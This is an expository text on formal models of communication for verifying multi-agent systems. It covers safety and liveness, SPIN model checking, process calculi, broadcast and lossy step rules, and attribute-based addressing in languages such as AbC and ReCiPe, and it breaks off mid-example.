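# Formal models of communication for verifying multi-agent systems

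## Agents, models and what it means to verify before deployment

Formal models of communication describe mathematically how the parts of a system, usually called *agents*, exchange messages. Engineers use these models to look for errors in a design before deployment. Each agent has its own local state and rules, and acts independently of the others. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars, network routers and software assistants that negotiate with one another.

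An agent that works correctly on its own can still fail when it has to work with others. Its message may get lost, or it may wait for an answer that no other agent will send. In *Toward Formal Models and Languages for Verifiable Multi-Robot Systems*, De Nicola, Di Stefano and Inverso (2018) reviewed languages for describing groups of cooperating robots. They point out that such failures are easy to overlook because they can arise unexpectedly from interactions between components.

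In this field, to *verify* a system means to show that every behaviour its model allows meets a stated requirement. This is much stronger than seeing the system work many times, and it needs exact definitions of "behaviour" and "requirement".

### States, steps and runs

An agent's *local state* is the information it currently stores that can affect what it does next. For example, a client may be idle or waiting for a reply, and a server may be ready for a request, working on one, or answering. A joint state gives the local state of both agents, so this pair has 2 × 3 = 6 joint states.

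A *transition system* is a set of states, one of them the starting state, together with labelled steps between them. In symbols it is a tuple (S, s₀, L, →), where S is the set of states, s₀ is the start, L is the set of labels, and → contains the triple (s, a, s′) whenever a step labelled a can take the system from s to s′. The client and server start out idle and ready. The plainest design has three steps:

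- *request* takes the client from idle to waiting and, in the same instant, the server from ready to working;
- *finish* takes the server from working to answering and leaves the client as it was;
- *reply* takes the server back to ready and the client back to idle.

Having sender and receiver move together is a modelling choice, and there are others.

A *run* is one path through the transition system. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat it as an infinite sequence of states in which a single indivisible action leads from each state to the next. If a program stops, they repeat its last state forever, so every run is infinite. A property is then a set of runs, and a system has the property when all of its runs belong to the set.

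### Safety and liveness

A *safety property* is a claim that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* is a claim that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety include freedom from deadlock (no state in which agents with work left all wait on one another) and first-come-first-served service. Their examples of liveness include termination and guaranteed service, meaning that every request is eventually satisfied.

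They defined both notions exactly. Let S\* be the set of finite sequences of states and S^ω the set of infinite ones. P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite prefix α such that αβ is outside P for every β in S^ω. A violation therefore happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can repair it. P is a liveness property if for every α in S\* there is some β in S^ω with αβ in P, so the good thing can still happen after any finite sequence of states.

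A tester who watches a system long enough can observe a safety violation, but can never observe a liveness violation, because a missing reply might still arrive later. Refuting a liveness property therefore requires an argument about infinite runs.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the requirement that a server stays locked until a key arrives, and that a key does arrive, combines a safety property (the server never unlocks early) with a liveness property (a key eventually arrives). A specification needs both parts. A server that refuses every request satisfies the safety property of never serving anyone out of turn, but it is useless.

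To state such requirements compactly, verifiers use *temporal operators*. Four are enough for most purposes:

- *Always* p: p holds in every state of the run from now on. Example: always, at most one robot is in the doorway.
- *Eventually* p: p holds now or in some later state of the run. Example: eventually, the client has its reply.
- *On all runs*: what comes next holds for every run that starts from the current state. Example: on all runs, the robot eventually reaches its charger.
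- *On some run*: what comes next holds for at least one such run. Example: on some run, the door eventually opens, so opening it is at least possible.

The operators can be combined. For example, "always eventually p" means that at any point p will become true at least once more, and "always, if there is a request, then eventually a reply" expresses guaranteed service. Linear temporal logic, the notation that the widely used checker SPIN accepts, has symbols for always ([]) and eventually (<>), while "on all runs" is implicit.

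### Model checking, step by step

*Model checking* automatically searches all the states of a model for a violation of a property. The client and server model has few enough states to search by hand. We now extend the design twice, in ways that look like improvements.

Suppose first that the client may stop waiting. A *timeout* step takes it from waiting back to idle and does not affect the server. The model has no clock, so a timeout can happen whenever the client is waiting. Suppose next that the server may throw away an answer it has not yet handed over. A *discard* step takes it from answering to ready. The table lists the six joint states and the steps out of each.

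| State | Client | Server | Plain design | Added by timeout | Added by discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | idle | ready | request → 2 | none | none |
| 2 | waiting | working | finish → 3 | timeout → 4 | none |
| 3 | waiting | answering | reply → 1 | timeout → 5 | discard → 6 |
| 4 | idle | working | not reachable | finish → 5 | none |
| 5 | idle | answering | not reachable | no way out | discard → 1 |
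| 6 | waiting | ready | not reachable | not reachable | timeout → 1 |

For the plain design, the search starts in state 1, follows request to state 2, finish to state 3, and reply back to state 1, which it has already visited. No steps remain to explore, and each of the three states reached has a step out, so the design cannot deadlock. The only cycle contains a reply, so every request gets a reply.

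With timeout added, the search again goes from state 1 to 2 to 3. Reply leads to a state already visited, so the checker follows the other step, timeout, to state 5. There the client can only send a request, which needs a ready server, and the server can only send a reply, which needs a waiting client, so neither can move. The checker stops and prints the path: request, finish, timeout. This path is a *counterexample*, the most useful output of a model checker, because an engineer can read it and see what went wrong. In this case, the client stopped waiting while the server still had a reply to send.

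Discard removes the dead end, and all six states are now reachable and have a way out. But guaranteed service fails, because the sequence request, timeout, finish, discard returns the system to the state where it began, and the system can repeat this sequence forever without sending a reply.

*The Model Checker SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997) describes how the SPIN tool finds that kind of failure with a second search. The user states a requirement by describing the forbidden behaviour, which SPIN turns into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts an infinite run if the run takes it through one of its accepting states infinitely often. SPIN steps the automaton and the system together. One depth-first search finds the accepting states that are reachable from the start, and a nested one checks whether each such state can reach itself again. If it can, the path to the state plus the loop is a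 counterexample. If no such loop exists, no run of the model shows the forbidden behaviour.

SPIN can also assume weak fairness, meaning that a process with a step that stays available forever eventually takes it. This assumption does not help the client here, because the loop already satisfies it: both agents act on every iteration.

The discard design is recoverable, meaning that from every point on every run, there is some run on which the system eventually returns to its starting state. The design with timeout alone is not recoverable, since nothing leads out of state 5. Linear temporal logic cannot express recoverability, which is one reason for having "on some run" as an operator.

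### Proof, simulation and testing

*Theorem proving* establishes a property by logical argument, usually with a proof assistant, a program that checks each inference. The standard argument for safety uses an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. In the plain design, one invariant is that the client is waiting exactly when the server is not ready. Request and reply each change both whether the client is waiting and whether the server is ready, and finish changes neither. The design therefore cannot deadlock, because if the client is idle, the server is ready and a request can happen, and if the client is waiting, the server can finish or reply.

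Proving liveness requires a quantity that decreases with every step and cannot decrease forever. Here it is the number of steps left until the reply, which is two when the server is working and one when it is answering. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) showed formally why safety proofs use invariants and liveness proofs use decreasing quantities.

If the server's work takes n stages, the same proof covers every n, while a model checker has to fix n first. The number of agents raises the same difficulty in a harder form. However, a proof takes human effort, and a failed one is ambiguous. Adding the timeout step breaks the invariant, but that alone does not show whether the design is wrong or the prover should have picked a better invariant. The two methods also support each other. Holzmann reports that researchers used the theorem prover HOL to confirm that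 one of SPIN's shortcuts preserves safety and liveness properties.

*Simulation* executes a model one run at a time. It takes little compute, and SPIN users normally begin with it, but it can reveal errors only in the runs it executes. If the timeout has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring at each opportunity, and each request gives it two opportunities, a simulation of a hundred requests misses the deadlock about 82% of the time.

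*Testing* runs the real agents. It has the same weakness as simulation but the great advantage of exercising the actual code, radios and motors. The manual *Using SPIN* explains that a model is an abstraction that keeps only certain aspects of a design. Model checking and theorem proving can therefore show that a fault is absent from the model, but not that the deployed agents behave as the model does.

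### Why interacting agents are hard to test

Agents that act independently can take their steps in many different orders, called *interleavings*, and the number of these grows quickly. If each agent takes nine steps in a fixed sequence, two agents can interleave their steps in 48,620 ways, and ten agents can do so in about 4 × 10⁸² ways. One test exercises one interleaving, and the tester often has little control over which. A fault that occurs only when three steps happen in a particular order may never appear in the laboratory, or may appear once and not recur.

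Model checking saves a lot of work by searching joint states instead of execution orders, since many orders pass through the same joint states. Ten agents with ten local states each have 10¹⁰ joint states, which can be searched in under three hours at a million states per second. Each further agent multiplies the total by ten, so the same search with twenty agents would take around three million years.

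These are worst cases. Holzmann writes that in practice the reachable part never approaches the full product, though it can still be too large to build. SPIN reduces it further by *partial order reduction*. If two agents each update something private, the order of the updates usually makes no difference to the property, so the tool explores only one order. This typically saves between 10 and 90 percent of memory and time. In the best case Holzmann reports, a leader election protocol, the number of states grew linearly with the number of processes instead of exponentially.

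The time and memory needed to check safety properties grow in proportion to the number of reachable states. Checking simple liveness properties takes twice as long and needs hardly any more memory. The resources a search needs therefore depend mainly on the model's size, and SPIN requires every model to be finite. Each process has finitely many control states, each variable finitely many values, and each message channel a fixed capacity.

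### Where the modelling languages came from

*A brief history of process algebra* (Baeten, 2004) traces the field to the early 1970s. Its best-known founding text is *Communicating Sequential Processes* (Hoare, 1978), usually shortened to CSP. Hoare proposed that parallel processes should not share variables. Instead, the sender names the receiver, the receiver names the sender, and whichever is ready first waits for the other. Hoare noted that a group of processes can wait forever in this way, and acknowledged that the paper offered no method for proving programs correct. A follow-up, *A Model for Communicating Sequential Processes*, gave a mathematical model based on traces, the possible sequences of interactions between a process and its environment.

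Robin Milner developed the Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS) and set it out in full in *A Calculus of Communicating Systems* (1980). CCS and the later form of CSP are *process calculi*, small formal languages for building systems by composing communicating processes, with algebraic laws for deciding when two descriptions are equivalent. Milner also contributed to theorem proving. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum, in *Arthur John Robin Gorell Milner*, lists among his achievements LCF, probably the first practical tool for machine-assisted proof with a theoretical basis.

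Gerard Holzmann built his checkers at Bell Labs. The first found a bug in a data-switch protocol in November 1980, and its descendant, SPIN, followed in 1989. SPIN's modeling language, Promela, is loosely based on CSP and Edsger Dijkstra's guarded commands, according to Holzmann's Dr. Dobb's article *Reliable design of concurrent software*. Promela allows both buffered messages and Hoare's synchronous communication, in which sender and receiver wait for each other.

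### What groups of robots add

Hoare's 1978 language makes two assumptions that suit a computer better than a swarm. The program text fixes the maximum number of processes that can run at once, and each process must name the process it sends to or receives from. De Nicola and colleagues list features of multi-robot systems that make both assumptions harder to satisfy.

Many such systems have no central control, so no robot can reliably learn the state of the whole group. A robot's information may also be out of date by the time it acts. Each robot has to coordinate using partial knowledge, most of which comes from its neighbours.

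Robots also join and leave. Some leave to recharge or because they break down, and an operator may add more to speed up the work. A robot that leaves in the middle of a task causes much the same problems as a crashed process in a computer network, and its partner may have to find another way to finish. A new robot may need to gather information before it can help. In a model of such a system, the set of agents therefore changes during a run.

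Finally, robots may have no fixed identities, or none that the others know. De Nicola and colleagues describe a foraging robot that has found food and recruits whichever neighbours are idle. Some popular research robots, such as the Kilobot, lack the hardware to send a message to one chosen recipient. A model of this behaviour has to define exactly what a message to any idle robot nearby means, including when there are several or none.

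## Messages, shared state and the main ways of sending

The designer of a model first has to decide whether it will contain messages. One option is to represent each message explicitly, as something that one agent sends and another receives. The other is *shared state*, where agents can read some of one another's variables. For example, a robot learns what its neighbour is doing by reading the neighbour's state. Several established verification languages use shared state.

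### The case for modelling messages

The argument for explicit messages has three premises:

1. Agents influence one another mainly through messages.
2. The order in which messages arrive, whether they arrive, and whom they reach can all change what the system does.
3. Delivery and blocking are facts about messages, so a model without messages cannot state them.

In *Modelling and Verification of Reconfigurable Multi-Agent Systems*, Abd Alrahman and Piterman (2021) assume that agents influence one another only by exchanging messages, though an agent can also sense part of its surroundings. It is safer to say that agents interact mainly through messages. Ants, for example, coordinate by *stigmergy*, in which one agent changes the environment and others react to the change without knowing who made it. A modeller can treat the environment as one more agent that sends and receives, but De Nicola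 and colleagues point out that this requires extra guarantees, for example that sensing and acting on the environment happen as single indivisible steps.

How messages are delivered can change what a system does. For example, a controller sends *go* and then *halt* to a robot that is standing still. If the messages arrive in order, the robot ends up stopped. If the network swaps them, *halt* has no effect because the robot is already stopped, and *go* then sets it moving. The robot also ends up moving if *halt* is lost. The outcome can also depend on who can observe whom. In a *voter model*, where each agent repeatedly copies a neighbour's opinion, this partly determines whether the group agrees or oscillates forever.

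Delivery means that a message submitted for a destination eventually arrives there, so it involves two events with a gap between them. If the robot reads the controller's variable directly, there is no gap. There is also no blocking, because a read succeeds at once and no agent waits for another. A modeller can restore both notions by adding a variable meaning "command sent but not yet seen", but that variable is in effect a message channel. The third premise is therefore that the model must include messages, which the modeller has to add by hand if the language does not provide them.

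### The case for shared variables

ISPL, the Interpreted Systems Programming Language, is the input language of the model checker MCMAS. Each ISPL agent has local variables, a *protocol* that lists the actions available in each local state, and an *evolution function* that updates the state according to every agent's actions. A special environment agent holds variables that the other agents may observe. Similarly, in *reactive modules*, a formalism by Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger, each module controls its own variables, and other modules can read the visible ones.

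The main advantage of shared-state models is that they have fewer states. Two agents with ten local states each have 100 joint states. A channel that holds up to three messages of four kinds has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 possible contents, so adding one raises the total to 8,500. Ten agents with a channel in each direction between every pair need 90 channels, with about 4 × 10¹⁷³ possible combinations of contents. Most of these are unreachable in practice, but a model without channels avoids them entirely. Shared-state models also suit *binary decision diagrams*, a data structure that stores very large sets of states compactly. Because an agent's knowledge depends on what it can observe, ISPL users can also check properties such as "every agent eventually knows that the task is done".

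The obvious objection is that robots in a field have no shared variables. In 1995, Attiya, Bar-Noy and Dolev, in *Sharing Memory Robustly in Message-Passing Systems*, gave a powerful answer to it. They proved that processors that can only exchange messages can emulate a shared variable, as long as a majority of them keep working and stay connected. Every processor keeps a copy of the variable together with a numerical label, and replaces its copy only when it hears of a higher label. The emulation then works as follows:

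- To write, the writer raises the label by one, sends the new value and label to all processors, and waits for acknowledgements from a majority.
- To read, a processor asks all the others for their copies, waits for a majority to reply, and picks the value with the highest label. Before returning that value, it sends it to all processors and again waits for a majority to acknowledge.

This works because any two majorities share a member. With five processors, suppose a write reached processors 1, 2 and 3, and a later read hears from 3, 4 and 5. Processor 3 supplies the new value, which the reader chooses because it has the higher label. Without the reader's second round, one reader could return the new value while a write is still under way, and a later reader could then return the old one. A write takes at most 2n messages and a read at most 4n, where n is the number of processors. In the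 robot example, *halt* would carry a higher label than *go*, so a late *go* would have no effect.

The emulation covers any *wait-free* algorithm whose variables each have one writer and many readers. An algorithm is wait-free if each processor can finish its operations however slow the others are. Attiya and colleagues concluded that designers can treat shared memory as a higher-level language for distributed algorithms. If they are right, a verifier can check the small shared-state model without also modelling the messages that the emulation sends.

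### Where the emulation stops helping

Abd Alrahman and Piterman reply that the result holds only in specific cases, under assumptions that have proved unrealistic in practice. They rely on *Passing Messages while Sharing Memory* (Aguilera, Ben-David and colleagues, 2018), which sets out these assumptions. The emulation lets the two models solve the same problems, but it does not preserve efficiency or timing, since a process that is prompt with shared memory may have to wait for others in the emulation. It also needs a majority of correct processes, and every process must know how many others there are and their identities. Robots that come and go and may have no fixed identities often cannot meet these conditions.

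Suppose twelve robots split into two groups of six that cannot communicate with each other. A majority is seven, so no robot can complete a read or a write until the groups reconnect. In the emulation by Attiya and colleagues, a processor cut off from a majority blocks but never returns a wrong value. If the agents run this emulation, a safety property proved with shared variables should carry over. A liveness property carries over only while a majority stays connected. Neither guarantee applies to agents that do not run the emulation.

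The emulation also does not extend to every kind of shared variable. Some operations read and change a variable in one indivisible step, such as "if this item is free, claim it". Attiya and colleagues note that some of these operations would let processors solve *consensus*, the problem of getting all of them to settle on one value, and that no algorithm can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one processor may fail. Such a step is easy to write into a shared-state model. For a crate on the floor it may be harmless, because only one gripper can close on the crate. For a booking that several agents record over a network, the model includes a step that no message protocol can guarantee without further assumptions.

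Abd Alrahman and Piterman's language, ReCiPe, combines variables inside each agent with messages between agents. With message passing alone, as in message-passing calculi, an agent's state is implicit in the structure of the expression that describes it, so it is awkward to model an agent that inspects its own state and adapts in the middle of an interaction.

Aguilera and colleagues based a different hybrid on data-centre hardware that lets one machine read another's memory directly. In their model, every process can send messages to every other, and small groups also share memory. Their consensus algorithm for this model can survive the crash of more than half the processes, which is impossible with messages alone. Attiya, Kumari and Schiller (2020) later studied the smallest number of failures that can split such a system into disconnected parts, in *Optimal Resilience in Systems that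 Mix Shared Memory and Message Passing*.

### Foraging and flocking in three languages

De Nicola and colleagues tested the choice by writing two standard robot tasks in three languages. In *foraging*, robots search for and collect items. In *flocking*, robots that start moving in different directions have to agree on one. The languages were Buzz, a programming language for robot swarms; ISPL; and SCEL, in which a sender addresses components by their attributes.

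Buzz robots communicate by broadcasting a key and a value to their neighbours, which can listen for that key without waiting. Buzz has no way to represent an environment, so the food items in the foraging scenario had to be modelled as robots too. A wandering forager broadcasts pickup requests. An item less than 50 cm away replies with the forager's identifier and stops listening. De Nicola and colleagues found that two foragers could still collect the same item, because the item might handle two requests before it stopped listening. In the SCEL version, each item held a single lock that a forager had to withdraw before collecting it.

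In the ISPL model, the environment agent recorded each item's position on a ten-by-ten grid and whether a robot had taken it. A robot on the same square as an item could pick it up. This model is shorter and easier to check, but it does not represent requests in transit from forager to item, so checking it could not have revealed the race that appeared in Buzz.

Buzz had a better tool for flocking, the *virtual stigmergy*, a table of keys and values that looks shared although each robot keeps its own copy. Every entry has a timestamp, and a newer entry replaces an older one as it spreads from neighbour to neighbour. When a robot reads an entry, it also sends the value to its neighbours, and any neighbour with something newer replies with it. The rule is much like the highest-label rule in the emulation of shared memory, but no robot waits for a majority, so a robot can always carry on but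 sometimes acts on an old value.

ISPL was less suitable, because exchanging messages would have required separate rules for every pair of robots, and the specification's length would have grown with the square of the number of robots. De Nicola and colleagues instead used the environment to store the direction of the last robot to move, which any robot could copy. MCMAS proved that two robots always end up moving in the same direction. With three or more, it found runs that cycle forever without agreement. In the original arena, a robot that reaches a wall can do nothing except copy. When De Nicola and colleagues removed the walls, so that robots leaving one edge of the grid reappeared on the opposite side, even two robots could fail to agree.

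These proofs and counterexamples are valid, but they concern robots that can see the last mover's direction instantly from anywhere on the grid. To represent delayed messages in ISPL, a modeller would have to add state variables and evolution rules to every agent, and sending data would require a separate action for each possible value. Buzz, whose communication is much closer to that of real swarms, offered good physical simulation but very little formal verification.

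De Nicola, Di Stefano and Inverso (2020) later tried to close this gap in *Multi-Agent Systems with Virtual Stigmergy* with a language called LAbS, which defines the virtual stigmergy exactly. Inserting value v for key x with timestamp t changes an agent's local copy L only if L has no entry for x or its entry has a timestamp below t. LAbS simplifies the timestamps by taking them from a global clock, while Buzz uses logical clocks that robots can maintain without a central time source.

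### Step rules for the handshake

Once a model does contain messages, its designer has to say exactly what sending one does. Process calculi do this with *step rules*, which derive the steps of a whole system from the steps of its parts. Write P —m!→ P′ if agent P can send message m and become P′, write Q —m?→ Q′ if Q can receive m and become Q′, and write P ∥ Q for the two running side by side. The rule for a handshake is:

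If P —m!→ P′ and Q —m?→ Q′, then P ∥ Q —τ→ P′ ∥ Q′.

If one agent can send m and the other can receive it, the pair can do both in a single step. CCS labels this step τ to mark it as internal to the pair, so no third agent can join it. Abd Alrahman and Piterman describe a receive with no sender as a hole that another system's send can fill, and they check properties only of *closed* systems, which have no holes.

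The client and server in the earlier example used handshakes, since each request and reply changed the state of both agents at once. A handshake model has no messages in transit, which keeps the state space small but also means that messages cannot be late, lost or reordered. The model is therefore faithful only if something in the real system, such as an acknowledgement that the sender waits for, rules out these problems too.

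ReCiPe extends the handshake to groups. An agent can send on a *multicast* channel only when every agent listening to the channel can receive, and then they all move together. In Abd Alrahman and Piterman's factory example, a production line recruits robots by broadcast, on the assumption that enough are available, and gives assembly orders by multicast, because the whole team must be ready.

### Step rules for buffered channels

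A buffered channel puts a queue between sender and receiver, so that sending and receiving become separate steps. Let w be the sequence of messages in channel c, oldest first. A first-in-first-out (FIFO) channel has two rules:

- Send: if P —c!m→ P′, then (P, w) → (P′, w·m). The sender moves on and m joins the end of the queue.
- Receive: if Q —c?m→ Q′, then (Q, m·w) → (Q′, w). The receiver takes the message at the front.

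An *unordered* channel holds a bag B instead of a sequence. A bag can contain the same message several times, but its messages have no order. Sending adds m to the bag. The receive rule becomes (Q, B + m) → (Q′, B), so the receiver can take any message in the bag. A *bounded* channel of capacity k accepts a message only when it holds fewer than k messages. The designer has to decide whether a sender waits when the channel is full or the message is lost. The bound also keeps the model finite, as SPIN requires.

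The table shows what happens when the controller sends *go* and then *halt* to a stopped robot. A state records what the controller has sent, what the channel holds and whether the robot is moving. In the shared-variable version, the controller overwrites a variable that the robot reads, and the robot eventually reads the last command.

| How the command travels | Reachable states | Does the robot always end up stopped? |
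|---|---|---|
| Handshake | 3 | Yes |
| Shared variable | 5 | Yes |
| FIFO channel, capacity 1 | 5 | Yes |
| FIFO channel, capacity 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Unordered channel, capacity 2 | 8 | No |
| FIFO channel, capacity 2, messages may vanish | 10 | No |

The shared-variable model gives the right verdict for a network that keeps messages in order and loses none, but the wrong verdict for the last two rows. A designer could not detect this error from the model alone.

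FIFO order holds only within each channel. If one controller sends *go* and another later sends *halt*, the robot can receive them in either order even when both channels are FIFO.

Attiya and colleagues modelled a network that behaves like the unordered channel with loss. It may drop messages or deliver them out of order, but it does not duplicate or corrupt them. A delivery step places a message in a processor's incoming buffer, and at its next computation step the processor takes every message delivered since its previous computation step.

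They recovered FIFO order on each link by letting a processor send its next message only after the other end has acknowledged the previous one. Only one message is then in transit on the link at a time, so no message can overtake another. However, each message requires a round trip, and if the other end crashes, the sender can never use that link again. This is one reason why their algorithm waits for any majority and never for a particular processor.

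### Step rules for broadcast

In a broadcast, one send can reach many receivers. Fokkink and van Glabbeek (2025), in *Formal Methods for Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, trace the usual rule to the Calculus of Broadcasting Systems (CBS). Here M and N can each be a single agent or a whole group:

If M —broadcast(m)→ M′ and N —receive(m)→ N′, then M ∥ N —broadcast(m)→ M′ ∥ N′.

A symmetric rule covers a broadcast from N. The combined step is itself labelled as a broadcast, so another group can still receive the same message, whereas a handshake produces τ, which no other process can join.

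This rule is not enough on its own. Suppose S is a sender and R₁ and R₂ are two receivers. If the model combines S with R₁ first, the rule gives a broadcast that R₁ has received, and combining the result with R₂ lets R₂ receive it too. But if the model combines R₁ with R₂ first, the rule can apply only if the pair R₁ ∥ R₂ can receive m as a unit. That takes a *joint-receive rule*:

If M —receive(m)→ M′ and N —receive(m)→ N′, then M ∥ N —receive(m)→ M′ ∥ N′.

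Suppose a sender S broadcasts to receivers R₁ and R₂. Without a rule that lets parallel processes receive the same message in one step, (S ∥ R₁) ∥ R₂ has a step in which both receivers get the message, but S ∥ (R₁ ∥ R₂) does not. Parallel composition is then no longer *associative*, so the network's behaviour depends on where the modeller put the brackets, which correspond to nothing in a real network.

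Two calculi for mobile wireless networks omit the rule, and *A Process Algebra for Wireless Mesh Networks* (2013) describes the consequences. In the Calculus for Mobile Ad Hoc Networks (CMN), composition is not associative, so the published lemma that rearranging the parts of a network does not change the steps it can take is false. A later extension of CMN contains the same mistake.

The other calculus, the ω-calculus, avoids the bracket problem with a rule that lets any rearrangement of a network take the same steps. The problem then reappears when networks that look equivalent alone are combined with another node. For example, two connected nodes that each receive one message look equivalent to a single node that receives two messages in a row, since the pair and the single node can each receive twice and then stop. But if another node broadcasts one message, both members of the pair can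 receive it and finish, while the single node still has to wait for a second message.

This counterexample refutes the ω-calculus theorem that equivalence is a *congruence*, meaning that replacing any part of a system with an equivalent part preserves the behaviour of the whole. The loss is serious because verifiers depend on such replacements to reduce a large network to a manageable one. Adding the joint-receive rule is a simple fix. Abd Alrahman and Piterman's definition of composition includes a joint-receive case, and they prove that their composition is associative.

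### Letting a receiver miss a message

Radio messages get lost, and many calculi build this into their rules. The *lossy rule* is:

If M —broadcast(m)→ M′, then M ∥ N —broadcast(m)→ M′ ∥ N.

N stays unchanged, even if it was in range and ready to receive. A symmetric rule covers broadcasts from N. *A Process Algebra for Wireless Mesh Networks* compares eleven broadcast calculi. Six of them, including CMN and the ω-calculus, are lossy in this way. The other five make every potential receiver take part in the step, and in most of them a receiver misses a message only if it is not ready to receive it.

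The lossy rule covers interference, collisions and faulty radios without modelling any of them. It is *nondeterministic*, meaning that each agent in range may receive or miss a message, with no probability attached to either outcome. A network that drops one message in a thousand therefore has the same model as one that drops nine in ten. If ten agents are in range, a single broadcast has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, one for each set of agents that receive it, and a model checker has to consider them all.

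The lossy model works well for safety properties. Its runs include every run in which all the receivers get the message, so a proof that no two robots ever enter the doorway together holds however many messages are lost. The model is too permissive for liveness because it also allows runs in which every message is lost, so delivery cannot be proved. It can also hide design mistakes among failures caused only by message loss. For this reason, Restricted Broadcast Process Theory, one of the lossy calculi, has a variant with reliable communication, which Fokkink and van Glabbeek describe as a way to find conceptual flaws unrelated to message loss.

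Aguilera and colleagues define a *fair-lossy* link, which falls between a link that may lose any message and one that loses none. It may drop messages, but if the sender sends a message infinitely often, a correct receiver gets it infinitely often. This condition applies to whole runs, so the step rule that allows loss stays in place. The assumption rules out runs in which the sender keeps trying forever and the network drops every attempt. It suits robots that repeat their messages, but it doesn't guarantee delivery for a robot that sends *halt* once.

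## Choosing who receives a message: names, channels and attributes

The step rules for handshakes and broadcasts leave open which agents count as possible receivers. A sender can pick them out by a fixed name, by a channel, or by a condition on the receivers' own state. To compare these, suppose a robot at position (2, 3) has found a crate that takes three robots to lift. It needs two idle helpers within 5 metres, and it does not know any robot's name. Four others are in the field:

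| Robot | Position | Distance | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 3) | 3 m | idle |
| B | (14, 3) | 12 m | idle |
| C | (2, 7) | 4 m | carrying an item |
| D | (6, 3) | 4 m | idle |

The request should reach A and D and no other robot.

### Fixed names

In Hoare's 1978 language, the sender's program contains the receiver's name, but the finder doesn't know which robot to name. A programmer could give it a list of all the robots so that it can ask each one whether it is idle and nearby. This takes two messages per robot and misses any robot that joined after the programmer wrote the list. Abd Alrahman and Piterman make a similar objection to visibly concurrent game structures, a formalism in which agents can reveal private variables to chosen others. The agents have to know one another's identities, so the formalism suits only closed systems with a fixed number of agents.

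### Channels that agents can send to one another

The *pi-calculus*, which Robin Milner, Joachim Parrow and David Walker developed from CCS, addresses messages to channels and allows a message to contain the name of a channel. Its main rule extends the handshake:

If P —c!t→ P′ and Q —c?x→ Q′, then P ∥ Q —τ→ P′ ∥ Q′[t/x].

Here P sends the channel name t on channel c, and Q′[t/x] is Q′ with t in place of x. Q can now send and receive on t, even if it had no access to t before. The set of agents that can talk to each other therefore changes during a run.

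Robots can recruit helpers this way if every robot's program contains one public channel, *help*, and each robot listens on it only while idle. The finder creates a private channel t and sends it on *help* twice. Each send is a handshake with one listening robot, so the finder gets exactly two helpers without learning their names. The three can then coordinate on t.

C is busy, so it does not listen and cannot be recruited. But the finder may well recruit B, which is 12 metres away, because the rule does not depend on distance. The modeller could give each area its own channel and make robots switch as they move, but every further condition multiplies the number of channels. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, and a sender that needs only one particular condition to hold has to try four channels.

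### Conditions on the receivers' attributes

An *attribute* is a named value in an agent's local state, such as its position or whether it is idle, that other agents can use to address messages. SCEL, the language in which De Nicola and colleagues gave each food item a lock, uses attributes this way. Its components store data items called tuples. A component can put a tuple into the store of every component whose attributes satisfy a condition, or withdraw a matching tuple from any one of them.

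AbC, by Yehia Abd Alrahman, Rocco De Nicola and Michele Loreti, reduces the idea to a small process calculus. Each component has a set of attributes and a process. The process sends with (v)@Π, where v is the message and Π is the *send predicate*, a condition on receivers. It receives with Π′(x), where Π′ is the *receive predicate*, a condition on the message and on the receiver's own attributes. A send is a single step with three parts:

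1. The sender replaces its own attributes in Π by their current values, which leaves a condition on the receivers alone.
2. Every other component tests this condition against its own attributes.
3. Each component that passes, and that is ready to receive a message its receive predicate accepts, takes the message. All the others discard it.

The send goes ahead even if no component qualifies.

The finder's send predicate is idle ∧ (x − this.x)² + (y − this.y)² ≤ 25, where "this" marks the sender's own attributes. The finder is at (2, 3), so the second part becomes (x − 2)² + (y − 3)² ≤ 25. The squared distance is 9 for A, 144 for B, and 16 for both C and D. C is not idle, so only A and D receive the request. A predicate on position can therefore express a limited range, but it describes the finder's choice of recipients rather than the physical range of its radio.

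The same two predicates can encode other ways of communicating:

| Pattern | Send | Receive predicate |
|---|---|---|
| One known agent | (m)@(id = 7) | true |
| Group | (m)@(group = g) | true |
| Publish-subscribe | (m, topic)@(true) | the message's topic equals the receiver's subscription |

In group communication, an agent joins or leaves a group by changing its own *group* attribute, and the sender selects which group receives the message. In publish-subscribe, the publisher attaches a topic to each message and sends it to everyone, and receivers select messages by topic. The sender does not need to know who the members or subscribers are in either case.

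However, a predicate cannot limit how many agents receive a message. If five idle robots are nearby, all five get the finder's request, and they need a further protocol to decide which two will go.

### ReCiPe: common variables and two kinds of guard

Abd Alrahman and Piterman's language ReCiPe combines attributes with channels that agents can learn during a run. All agents have the same set of *common variables*, such as a robot's type and whether it already has a team, but each agent keeps its own values for them. A renaming function f links each common variable to the agent's local variable. The designer of one agent can therefore write conditions on others without knowing how they store their data.

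Every agent has two guards:

- The *send guard* gˢ depends on the sender's state, the channel, the data and the common variables. Once the sender fills in everything except the common variables, the result is a predicate π on receivers.
- The *receive guard* gʳ determines which channels the agent is connected to in its current state. It always holds for the *broadcast channel*, written ★, so no agent can disconnect from that one. The other channels are *multicast* channels.

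A message is a tuple (ch, d, i, π) of channel, data, sender and predicate. Only one agent sends at a time. For the send to happen, each other agent j must satisfy one of three conditions:

- j is connected to ch, satisfies π and takes a receive step;
- j is not connected to ch and stays as it is;
- ch is ★, j does not satisfy π, and j stays as it is.

None of these covers an agent that is connected to a multicast channel but fails π, so such an agent blocks the send. The predicate therefore filters the receivers on ★, whereas on a multicast channel every connected agent must satisfy it for the send to go ahead. Agents are also input-enabled for broadcasts, meaning they can accept one in any state, although accepting it may change nothing.

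### Recruiting a team in a factory

Abd Alrahman and Piterman's factory example shows how the parts fit together. A production line has to assemble product 1, which needs robots of types 1 and 2, or product 2, which needs types 1 and 3. It does not know any robot's identity. The common variables are @type, @asgn (whether a robot has a team) and @rdy (the production stage it is ready for). The line's send guard is, in effect:

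(ch = ★ ∧ ¬@asgn ∧ @type is one the product needs) ∨ (ch = lnk ∧ @rdy = stage)

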